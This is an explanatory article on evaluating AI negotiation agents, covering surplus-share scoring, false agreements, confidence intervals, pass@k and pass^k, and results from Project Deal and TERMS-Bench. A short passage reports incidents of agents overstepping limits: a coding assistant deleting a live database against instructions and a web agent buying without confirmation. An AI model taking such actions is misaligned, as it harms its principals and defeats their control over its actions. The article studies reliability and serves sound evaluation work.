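# Measuring how well AI agents negotiate across many interactions

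## What an AI agent does when it negotiates, and how one result is scored

An AI negotiation agent is software that bargains over a price or a contract for a person or an organisation. Many recent agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and bargain in ordinary written sentences. Measuring such an agent means finding out what terms it obtains, how often it fails to reach a deal, and how often it accepts a deal it should have refused. The measurement starts with the score of a single negotiation.

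### One negotiation from start to finish

Suppose a seller will not accept less than $60 for a used desk, and a buyer will not pay more than $100. The buyer has an AI agent do the bargaining, which makes the buyer the agent's *principal*. The other party is the *counterpart*, which can be a person, another AI agent, or a simulator (a program that plays the part in a test). *Negotiating with a robot*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, describes this arrangement at Walmart, where the retailer specifies its budgets and needs and the software negotiates with human suppliers.

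The $60 and the $100 are the parties' *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A reservation value usually comes from the party's alternatives. If a shop down the road sells much the same desk for $100, the buyer has no reason to pay $101 here.

An AI agent consists of a model and its written instructions, tools and settings. A test measures this whole *configuration*, because the same model with different instructions may open lower or give up sooner. Changing any part makes a different configuration, and earlier results may not hold for it.

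The two sides then trade offers. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, describe alternating-offers rules, under which one side opens, the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away, and they keep taking turns. Say the seller asks $95 for the desk. The buyer's agent offers $62, the seller comes down to $84, the agent goes up to $70, the seller tries $78, the agent offers $75, and the seller accepts.

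A language model only produces text, so someone has to decide which parts count as an offer. "I could maybe see $75" might be a bid, a hint, or a comment on the usual price of a desk. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that this ambiguity rules out automatic scoring of free conversation at scale. In their simulator, the model uses separate commands to make an offer, answer one and send a message, and only the offers and answers are binding. Before the first turn, the model receives its role, its limit, the formula for its gain and a description of the item. On each turn it writes reasoning that the counterpart cannot see, and then its commands. The negotiation stops when one side accepts or quits, or after ten rounds.

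In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models negotiate, each turn consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a message, and a price if the decision is an offer. An agent cannot take back a concession, so a buyer that has offered $70 cannot later offer $65. In both designs, the agent knows its own reservation value and has to guess the other side's.

### From a price to a score

At any price between $60 and $100, both parties do at least as well as they would by walking away. The $40 gap is the *surplus*, and a deal divides it. At $75 the buyer pays $25 less than their limit and the seller gets $15 more than theirs. The buyer's *surplus share* is

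(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit) = (100 − 75) / (100 − 60) = 25/40 = 0.625

and the seller's is 15/40, or 0.375. For comparison, the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950 predicts an even split when neither side has the stronger fallback. That would put the desk at $80, so the buyer's agent did somewhat better than the textbook.

A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*. Neither side gets any of the surplus, so the surplus share for that negotiation is zero. Bergemann and colleagues compute the share over valid deals only, which makes it a *conditional surplus share*. The two figures can differ widely. An agent that insists on $65 for the desk and gets it half the time has a conditional surplus share of 0.875 and a surplus share of about 0.44.

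If the buyer and seller of the desk fail to agree, they lose $40 of possible gain, but this does not prove that either bargained badly. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's limit, no voluntary trading rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through without an outside subsidy. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as background to their finding that even the strongest agents leave some gains unrealised.

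Sometimes an impasse is the correct result. If the buyer's limit had been $50, no price would have suited both sides, and the agent should have walked away. A deal in that situation is a *false agreement*, which leaves at least one party worse off than no deal. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, 200 of the 600 listings were cases of this kind, so a model that closed every deal would have failed a third of the test.

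### The same $75 with other limits

An outsider who learns only that the desk sold for $75 cannot score the deal. Here is that price under five pairs of reservation values:

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Surplus | What $75 means for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $100 | $40 | Gains $25, a share of 0.625 |
| $60 | $80 | $20 | Gains $5, a share of 0.25 |
| $72 | $100 | $28 | Gains $25, a share of 0.89 |
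| $60 | $70 | $10 | Pays $5 over the limit, though a good deal was possible |
| $80 | $70 | None | Loses $5, and so does the seller: a false agreement |

The buyer gains the same $25 in the first and third rows, but the total available differs because it depends on the seller's limit, which the seller has good reason to hide. In a simulation, the experimenter sets both limits and can compute the buyer's share exactly. In real use, the principal knows only one limit, often roughly, so the $40 in the denominator is a guess. The 21% discount from the $95 asking price is a poor substitute for the share, because the seller chose that price.

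Even when both limits are known, an agent's share of the surplus can change with the size of the surplus. In simulated supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) doubled the retail price of the goods, which tripled the margin that buyer and seller had to divide. The buyers' average share of the surplus in agreed deals rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. The flagship model's buyer share stayed comparatively stable, while two smaller models' results moved further in the buyer's favour. Dividing by the surplus therefore puts a $40 desk negotiation and a $40,000 contract on the same scale, but the same agent may still score differently on each.

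### From programmed bidders to language models

Economists had formal models of bargaining decades before there were bargaining programs ready to be tested. Since 2010, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has compared such programs in a yearly tournament. The first had 7 participants, and Aydoğan and colleagues count more than 850 over 16 editions. In the classic format, agents with private preferences exchange structured bids without conversation. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes how the organisers changed the challenge over the years, from simple two-party talks to domains with around 10^30 possible deals, and later to repeated negotiations with the same opponents. The 2022 edition ran 85,500 sessions among 19 agents, partly to even out the luck of randomly generated scenarios.

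Agents that bargain in prose came from a separate line of work. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to bargain with humans in English, using 5,808 dialogues in which people divided up books, hats and balls. Large language models then removed most of the need for special training. They also added persuasion, because a language model can give reasons for its price, while the older agents worked only with numbers (*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) applied the tournament format to language-model agents. ANAC, the older competition, expects its 2027 edition to include a league in which agents bargain with people through text (ANAC, 2026).

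### Why volume changes the question

Large firms such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents at scale to negotiate supplier contracts (MIT Sloan, 2026). How much the agents may decide varies between firms. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets them settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently purchased goods without human approval, while at Maersk a person approves the final agreement. Agents have also negotiated in experimental marketplaces such as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where they traded employees' belongings on the employees' behalf.

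AI agents appeal to large buyers mostly because they can handle so many negotiations. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring people to bargain with them would have cost more than it brought in. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that Pactum, the company that makes Walmart's software, claimed in 2023 that its system had helped the retailer negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously. Pactum was describing its own product, but only the rough scale matters here.

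A firm about to hand 10,000 purchases to an AI agent needs to know the agent's typical result, how widely results vary around it, and how far to trust an estimate made from a limited number of trials. Whether $75 was a good price matters to someone buying one desk, but the answer is of little use to the firm. Suppose one configuration averages a share of 0.50 on desks like this one and another averages 0.55. Nobody would notice the $2 difference in a single transcript, but it comes to $20,000 over 10,000 negotiations. Similarly, a fault that produces a false agreement once in a thousand negotiations would probably never show up in a demonstration, but it would occur about ten times in 10,000.

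### Four statistical terms and one small example

Suppose the buyer's agent negotiates for the desk 25 times, with the same limits of $60 and $100 and the same kind of counterpart. The results differ from run to run because language models usually generate text with some randomness.

| Result | Number of negotiations | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $70 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Deal at $75 | 6 | 0.625 |
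| Deal at $80 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Deal at $85 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Impasse | 4 | 0 |

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The 25 shares add up to 12.5, so the mean is 0.50. Over the 21 deals alone it would be about 0.60.

The *standard deviation* describes how far a single result typically lies from the mean. The squared distances of the results from the mean of 0.50 add up to 1.5. Dividing that sum by 24, one less than the number of results, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.25. Most of that spread comes from the four impasses, each half a point below the mean.

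The *standard error* is how far the mean of a fresh batch of 25 negotiations would typically land from the agent's true long-run average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, here 0.25/√25 = 0.05. Running more negotiations does not make the agent's results less variable, so the standard deviation stays at around 0.25. The standard error does shrink, but halving it takes four times as many negotiations.

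A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the mean and the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean, which gives 0.40 to 0.60 here. The 95% means that if many people each ran 25 such negotiations and computed an interval this way, roughly 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true long-run average. The calculation assumes that the results are independent of one another, and the interval applies only to negotiations like the ones in the sample, not to negotiations over cars or with a tougher seller.

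The interval estimates the agent's average share, not its share of the next deal. The $75 deal, with a share of 0.625, falls outside the interval but is an ordinary result for this agent. For a principal buying many desks, the average matters more than any single deal because it determines the total gain. With $40 of surplus in each negotiation, an average share between 0.40 and 0.60 means an average gain of $16 to $24 per desk, or $160,000 to $240,000 over 10,000 desks. If the tester ran 2,500 trials instead of 25 and again found a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the range would narrow to between $196,000 and $204,000, provided that future desks and sellers resemble those in the trials.

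## Why one successful negotiation says little

All 25 desk negotiations had the same limits and the same kind of seller, but the results ranged from a deal at $70 to no deal. Someone who watched only one of them would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing the best price and about a one-in-six chance of seeing an impasse. Either result would have been misleading, because the agent's average surplus share was 0.50.

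Real use adds more variation because the goods, the seller and the principal's instructions also change between purchases. A good result may come from a good agent, but it may also come from an easy scenario, a counterpart who concedes easily, instructions that happened to be worded well, or chance.

### Four things that can change the result

A language model writes text in small pieces, usually picking each one partly at random from several likely candidates. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model picks the most likely piece each time. Even then, it may negotiate differently from one run to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and outcomes still varied between runs. They attribute this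 to causes such as tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how busy the provider's servers are.

Removing the randomness from a model's text generation doesn't reliably help it succeed on every run either. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this with three smaller models operating a desktop computer. The share of tasks that a model completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

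The scenario can matter even more. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a higher retail price alone raised the buyers' share. A change of subject can have a much larger effect. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox-Bench, a test that simulates office work such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of its attempts at the retail tasks and 8.3% of its attempts at the car-insurance tasks. An insurer who had seen only a retail demonstration would have greatly overestimated how well the model handled car-insurance work.

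Counterparts differ too. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated customers different personalities and found pass rates of 50% and 100% on the same task, depending on the personality. But they ran only 19 customer-support simulations across five tasks, so chance could easily have produced that gap. A counterpart that runs on a language model also adds randomness. The simulated user in Thinkingbox words its replies differently each time, so repeating a task never produces quite the same conversation.

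Results can also depend on how the instructions are worded. Strictly speaking, new wording makes a new configuration, but a principal would expect "don't go above $100" and "your maximum is $100" to produce the same results. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task's instructions in five equivalent ways and found that some models' success rates dropped noticeably, though the same models mostly coped well with simulated technical faults. Even when the wording stays the same, an agent can interpret vague instructions differently from one run to the next. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues spelled out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%.

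The price reached in a negotiation can depend on the scenario, the counterpart, the instructions and the model's own randomness, and nobody can tell from one transcript which of these produced it. To measure the model's randomness, a tester has to repeat the same scenario with the same counterpart and instructions. The tester then has to vary the other three factors deliberately to measure their effects. Statistical methods can use these results to divide the total variation among its sources.

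### What one success rules out

Suppose the buyer counts a negotiation as a success if the agent gets the desk for $80 or less. The agent tries once and succeeds. The buyer can tell little from this one result about how often the agent would succeed in the long run.

A 95% confidence bound excludes only the success rates that would have given the observed result a probability below 5%. With one success in one trial, that probability equals the success rate, so the buyer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 5% of the time. That is not enough to justify hiring it. Someone who knows how similar agents perform could reasonably believe the rate is higher, but that belief would rest on the other agents' results.

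An agent that fails 1% of its negotiations passes a single test 99% of the time, and one that fails 10% passes 90% of the time, so one test does very little to tell them apart. Over 10,000 negotiations, the first agent fails about 100 times and the second about 1,000 times.

### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures for an agent that makes several attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

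pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts (pass@8) is above 99.99%, but its chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8) is 16.8%. The gap between the two measures widens as the number of attempts grows.

Mark Chen and colleagues used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write computer code. The measure suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. A buyer can rarely do that in a negotiation, because once the agent agrees to pay $95 for a desk, the buyer is committed to the purchase. For an agent that works unattended, pass^k is usually more relevant. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests.

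In practice nobody knows p, so a tester has to estimate both measures from a limited number of trials. Say the agent got the desk for $80 or less in 8 of 10 trials. The *plug-in* estimator puts the observed rate of 0.8 into the formulas above. The *combinatorial* estimator considers every possible group of k trials among the ten and counts how many groups contain at least one success, or only successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, the four calculations are:

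| Measure and estimator | Formula | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k, combinatorial | 1 − C(2, k)/C(10, k) | 97.8% | 100% |
| pass@k, plug-in | 1 − 0.2^k | 96.0% | over 99.99% |
| pass^k, combinatorial | C(8, k)/C(10, k) | 62.2% | 2.2% |
| pass^k, plug-in | 0.8^k | 64.0% | 16.8% |

The two estimates of pass^k are nearly equal for two attempts but differ by a factor of more than seven for eight. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials out of ten avoids both failures, which gives an estimate of 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimator instead uses 80% as the agent's true success rate and calculates the chance that eight new attempts would all succeed, which is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

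Each estimator has a drawback. With ten trials and k = 8, the combinatorial estimator can produce only four values: 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight, and zero after seven or fewer. If the true success rate is 80%, about a third of ten-trial batches give an estimate of zero and about a tenth give 100%. The estimator is still *unbiased*, because its estimates average to the correct 16.8% over many batches. The plug-in estimates vary less, but they average about 29%, because extra successes in a batch raise the eighth power by more than the same number of extra failures lowers it.

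Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use the combinatorial estimator. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimator despite its bias, because the combinatorial one gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks.

Neither choice makes up for having only ten trials. A standard 95% interval for 8 successes in 10 runs from about 44% to 97%. Raising those limits to the eighth power gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 82% for the chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

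### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

Things get worse when a tester pools several scenarios and raises the overall average to a power. Suppose an agent always succeeds in half of its scenarios and succeeds 80% of the time in the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and 0.9^10 is about 35%. But the agent is certain to succeed ten times out of ten in the first half, and does so with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%, in the second. The true average pass^10 is therefore

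(1 + 0.107) / 2 = 0.55

or about 55%. The tester has to apply the power to each scenario separately and average afterwards. Li and colleagues do this, so their plug-in figures avoid this particular error.

The 35% is the chance that a firm sending the agent into ten different purchases, each equally likely to be easy or hard, succeeds in all ten (0.9^10). The 55% applies to a firm that picks one purchase at random and repeats it ten times, as with a standing order from one supplier. A published pass^k nearly always measures repetition of the same scenario, so for a buyer with varied purchases it isn't the chance that all of a week's purchases succeed.

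### Twenty attempts at the same task

No large negotiation experiment has yet become the standard reference for pass^k, and the best evidence comes from other kinds of work. For Thinkingbox-Bench, Li and colleagues gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks. In each attempt, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and changes them according to a company policy. It passes only if the final records match the required result, with nothing missing and nothing extra. These are four of the models:

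| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Kimi K3 passed nearly every task at least once, but it succeeded on every attempt for fewer than one in seven. GPT-6 Astra had almost the same average but succeeded on every attempt for more than three times as many tasks. Testing each model once per task would have shown little difference between them.

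The table also shows that GPT-5.4's chance of success varied widely between tasks. If it had been 65% on every task, GPT-5.4 would have passed all 20 attempts on about one task in 5,000, but it did so on a quarter of them. The choice of estimator still matters at this scale, since GPT-5.4's plug-in pass^20 is 30.6%, five points above the plain count. Claude Opus 5's published pass^20 of 47.53% is exactly 241 tasks out of 507, so it appears to be the plain count, even though the paper describes the column as plug-in estimates.

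An observer may not recognise a failed attempt. Li and colleagues reviewed 79,853 failures by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed some record and then ended the conversation normally. Most would have looked like successes to someone reading the conversation. Similarly, a friendly negotiation that ends in a deal at $75 looks the same whether the buyer's limit was $100 or $70, although a buyer with a $70 limit has overpaid.

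Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an agent's *capability*, which is how often it succeeds on average, from its *consistency*, which is how reliably it gets the same outcome when it repeats the same task. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. A principal can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail. The chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task (pass^5) is 60% for the first agent and 7.8% for the second.

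Their consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. It equals 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. Five runs per task are few for this measure, because chance tends to make five outcomes look more uniform than the underlying rate. With five runs, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04.

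The researchers tested their 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Accuracy had risen steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, which includes consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, had improved only a little. None of these tests involved bargaining. Because a negotiation can end at many different prices, an agent could also reach a deal every time and still pay erratic prices. The results show that a capable agent isn't automatically a consistent one, and negotiation is unlikely to be an exception.

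### Project Deal

The clearest demonstration from actual bargaining is Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. The company recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. These interviews became the agents' instructions. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees they represented.

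Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real until the end. The real one was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to hand over the goods.

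One of the items, a broken folding bicycle, sold for $65 when an Opus agent represented the seller and for $38 when a Haiku agent represented the same seller with the same buyer. The difference is large, but it comes from only two negotiations, and either could have gone differently if repeated.

The pooled data are better evidence. The *p-values* in this table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the choice of model made no difference:

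| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items sold by both models | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

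The median item cost $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. But the gap for the bicycle was $27, more than seven times the average gap for the 44 items that both models sold. Anthropic offered the bicycle as an illustration, and illustrations tend to be extreme cases.

The p-value for those 44 items also implies that the individual differences had a standard deviation of roughly $9 around the mean of $3.64. If the differences followed a bell curve, which is only an approximation, Haiku would have got the higher price for about one item in three. An employee who compared the models on a single item could easily have concluded that Haiku was the better negotiator.

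Simple averages were misleading in another case. Items sold by agents told to bargain aggressively went for about $6 more, but the participants who gave those instructions had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1 (p = 0.275). Agents told to bargain aggressively didn't pay less when buying, either.

Participants mostly failed to notice which model had served them better. At the end, they saw and ranked the results of all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur about 35% of the time if all 28 had chosen by coin toss (*sign test*, p = 0.345). Participants rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale.

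In the real market, each person took part in about five deals on average, and a difference of a couple of dollars on each is easy to miss, especially when the bundles also contain different things. The survey was also small. A split of 17 to 11 is compatible with a true preference for Opus among anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80% of people. It shows that the disadvantage wasn't obvious to those who had it, but it doesn't prove that nobody could tell.

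The experiment has limits. Anthropic was comparing its own models, the participants were volunteers from its staff, and the market was friendly. Models were assigned at random, but the deals that went through were not a random selection. Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder, in which case the price effects estimated from all the deals would be too high.

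### When one failure is enough

A single failure gives as little information about rates as a single success. One failure in one trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails at least 5% of the time. Some questions are not about rates, though. If a vendor claims that its agent can never exceed the principal's limit, one $105 purchase with a $100 limit disproves the claim, even if the next thousand purchases stay within the limit.

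Rabanser and colleagues collect several incidents of this kind from outside negotiation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts on websites, bought something without the user's confirmation. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and he won damages at a tribunal, where the chatbot's average accuracy would not have been a defence.

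One very bad deal can also be reason enough to stop using an agent. At an average gain of $20 per desk, 10,000 negotiations earn the buyer $200,000. If the agent signs just one contract in those 10,000 that loses $500,000, the buyer ends up $300,000 worse off. A principal who sees such a contract in the first hundred negotiations has good reason to stop the agent without waiting for a precise estimate of how often they occur. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine on average.

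Before blaming an agent for a failed test, testers have to check that the test itself was correct. τ-bench originally included 50 airline tasks, and a later review found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could do the right thing and still fail. A negotiation test can have the same problem. If the tester enters the seller's minimum price as $60 instead of $160, a buyer's agent that can pay at most $100 gets a zero for correctly walking away.

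## Choosing what to score in each negotiation

If testers count every desk bought for $80 or less as a success, a $61 purchase scores the same as an $80 one, and an agent that correctly walks away from a seller who won't go below $110 counts as a failure. Testers can record much more than success or failure, but each measure requires different information, and a bad negotiator can do well on almost any one of them.

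### Deals, shares and false agreements

The *agreement rate* is the easiest measure to understand:

agreement rate = deals / negotiations in which a deal was possible

Telling whether a deal was possible requires knowing both parties' reservation values. A firm that doesn't know its suppliers' limits has to calculate its deal rate over all negotiations, which counts correct refusals and missed opportunities alike as failures. An agent can also reach a 100% deal rate by paying whatever the seller asks.

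The *false agreement rate* covers the cases in which the agent should have walked away:

false agreement rate = deals / negotiations in which no price suited both sides

Measuring the rate of false agreements also requires knowing both sides' limits. An agent that refuses every offer gets a perfect score of 0%. So does an agent that never notices that no price suits both sides but happens to face sellers who leave first. Testers should therefore record who ended each negotiation. They should also record who lost money. If the seller's limit is $80 and the buyer's is $70, a deal at $65 is a false agreement, but it leaves the buyer $5 better off and the seller $15 worse off.

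The *surplus share* depends on the price as well as on whether there was a deal:

surplus share = average of (principal's gain / available surplus)

The average covers every negotiation in which a deal was possible, including impasses, and a deal beyond the principal's limit counts as a negative share. Every negotiation has the same weight, so an agent can score well while doing badly on the purchases that matter most. For example, an agent that secures 90% of a $10 surplus in each of nine negotiations and 10% of a $1,000 surplus in a tenth has a surplus share of 0.82, but it has gained only $181 of a possible $1,090, or 17%. Dividing the total gain by the total surplus avoids this problem.

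The agent's role can also distort the score. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the seller names the first price. When two copies of OpenAI's o3 model bargained with each other, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus on average. An agent that mostly sold in this simulator would look better than an equally skilled agent that mostly bought.

The *conditional surplus share* leaves out the impasses:

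conditional surplus share = sum of the shares in all deals / number of deals

It needs the same two limits, and an agent can raise it by refusing to deal with difficult counterparts.

### How walking away raises the conditional score

Suppose a deal was possible in N negotiations and the agent closed D of them. Impasses add nothing to the sum of the shares, so the sum over all N negotiations equals the sum over the D deals. Therefore

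(sum of shares) / N = (D / N) × (sum of shares) / D

surplus share = agreement rate × conditional surplus share

In the 25 desk negotiations, the agent's surplus share of 0.50 is its agreement rate of 0.84 times its conditional surplus share of 0.595. If an agent closes no deals, its surplus share is zero and its conditional surplus share is undefined, because there are no deals to average.

Now suppose an agent meets 50 easygoing sellers, from whom it can get a share of 0.70, and 50 tough ones, from whom it can get 0.30. It could deal with all of them or only with the easygoing ones:

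| Behaviour | Agreement rate | Conditional surplus share | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with everyone | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Walks away from tough sellers | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Walking away doesn't get the agent a better price from anyone. With $40 of surplus in each desk, it cuts the average gain from $20 to $14, but someone who looked only at completed deals would think the agent had improved.

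Bergemann and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to imitate negotiations that a stronger model had conducted with itself. These are its results against GPT-4.1 before and after that training, on listings where a deal was possible:

| Qwen3-14B's role | Agreement rate | Conditional surplus share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, before | 97.25% | 39.4% | 38% |
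| Seller, after | 49.25% | 58.0% | 29% |
| Buyer, before | 97.25% | 23.3% | 23% |
| Buyer, after | 71.75% | 44.8% | 32% |

The trained seller got much better terms in its deals but lost so many deals that it ended up worse off. The trained buyer also lost deals, but its better terms more than made up for them. A rising conditional share alongside a falling agreement rate can therefore be good or bad for the principal, and the tester has to multiply the two to find out. (The products are approximate, because the agreement rate includes a few deals that broke a party's limit and the share does not.)

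The table can't show how much of the higher conditional share came from better bargaining and how much from avoiding hard cases. Comparing prices on listings the model closed both before and after training would help separate the two.

### Sessions that disappear

Some negotiations end with neither a deal nor a refusal because the software times out, the counterpart stops replying, or the conversation grows too long for the model to process. Suppose an agent starts 100 negotiations in which a deal is possible. It closes 72 with an average surplus share of 0.60, reaches an impasse in 8, and never finishes the other 20. If the log keeps only finished negotiations, the agreement rate is 72/80, or 90%, and the average surplus share is 0.54, counting no deal as zero. Over all 100, the figures are 72% and 0.43.

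The conditional surplus share is 0.60 either way, so it can't be used to detect the lost sessions. If the agent offered more than its principal's limit in one of them, that offer is missing from the record too.

Long negotiations may be the most likely to go missing. Bergemann and colleagues had this problem in training because each round added about 1,100 *tokens* (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and the model could handle only 16,000. They point out that discarding sessions that ran too long would have biased the training data towards short negotiations, so they ended each one as a walk-away with no reward. A tester can do much the same by numbering every negotiation before it starts, counting any without a recorded deal as an impasse, and reporting how many were abandoned and why.

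A log can also record a deal as a failure. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had small language models divide goods in free conversation while a program searched the text for acceptances. For one model, the program recorded three failures in 30 runs. The researchers read those three conversations and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, but the program looked for it on a separate line. The correction raised the agreement rate from 90% to about 97%. An earlier version of the program had put it at 70%.

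### Thirteen models against a simulated counterpart

TERMS-Bench makes the most detailed use of these measures. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) uses it to test 13 language models against a counterpart that decides by formula.

At the start of each negotiation, the simulator draws three hidden traits for the counterpart: a reservation value (the limit on the price it will accept), a level of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its limit. It is more likely to accept an offer well inside that limit, and more likely to accept when it is in a hurry or the deadline is near. Its counteroffers usually move part of the way towards the limit, with some random variation. Another language model, GPT-5.2, puts these decisions into words but can't change them. The testers therefore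 know the traits and decision rules that the agent has to guess.

Each model negotiated 1,800 times, half as buyer and half as seller, and no deal was possible in 600 of those negotiations. All the models faced the same scenarios with the same hidden traits, so no model had an easier set of counterparts. The table shows five of them, along with a simple rule that gives up 30% of its remaining room with every offer:

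| Agent | Agreement rate | Conditional surplus share | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

Eleven of the 13 models closed at least 97% of the possible deals, but their surplus shares ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate but the second-lowest surplus share. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did worse than the fixed rule on every measure in the table.

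GLM-5.1 got the best terms in the deals it closed, but it missed about one possible deal in twenty and finished slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 overall. The 95% intervals around their surplus shares (0.670 to 0.702 and 0.680 to 0.708) overlap heavily, so their order could easily be due to chance.

In the 600 negotiations with no possible deal, 12 models never made a false agreement and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. This result is less impressive because the simulated counterpart never goes beyond its own limit, so a false agreement could happen only if the agent broke its principal's limit. The models ended between 6% and 100% of these negotiations themselves. Some mostly kept talking until the counterpart left or the rounds ran out.

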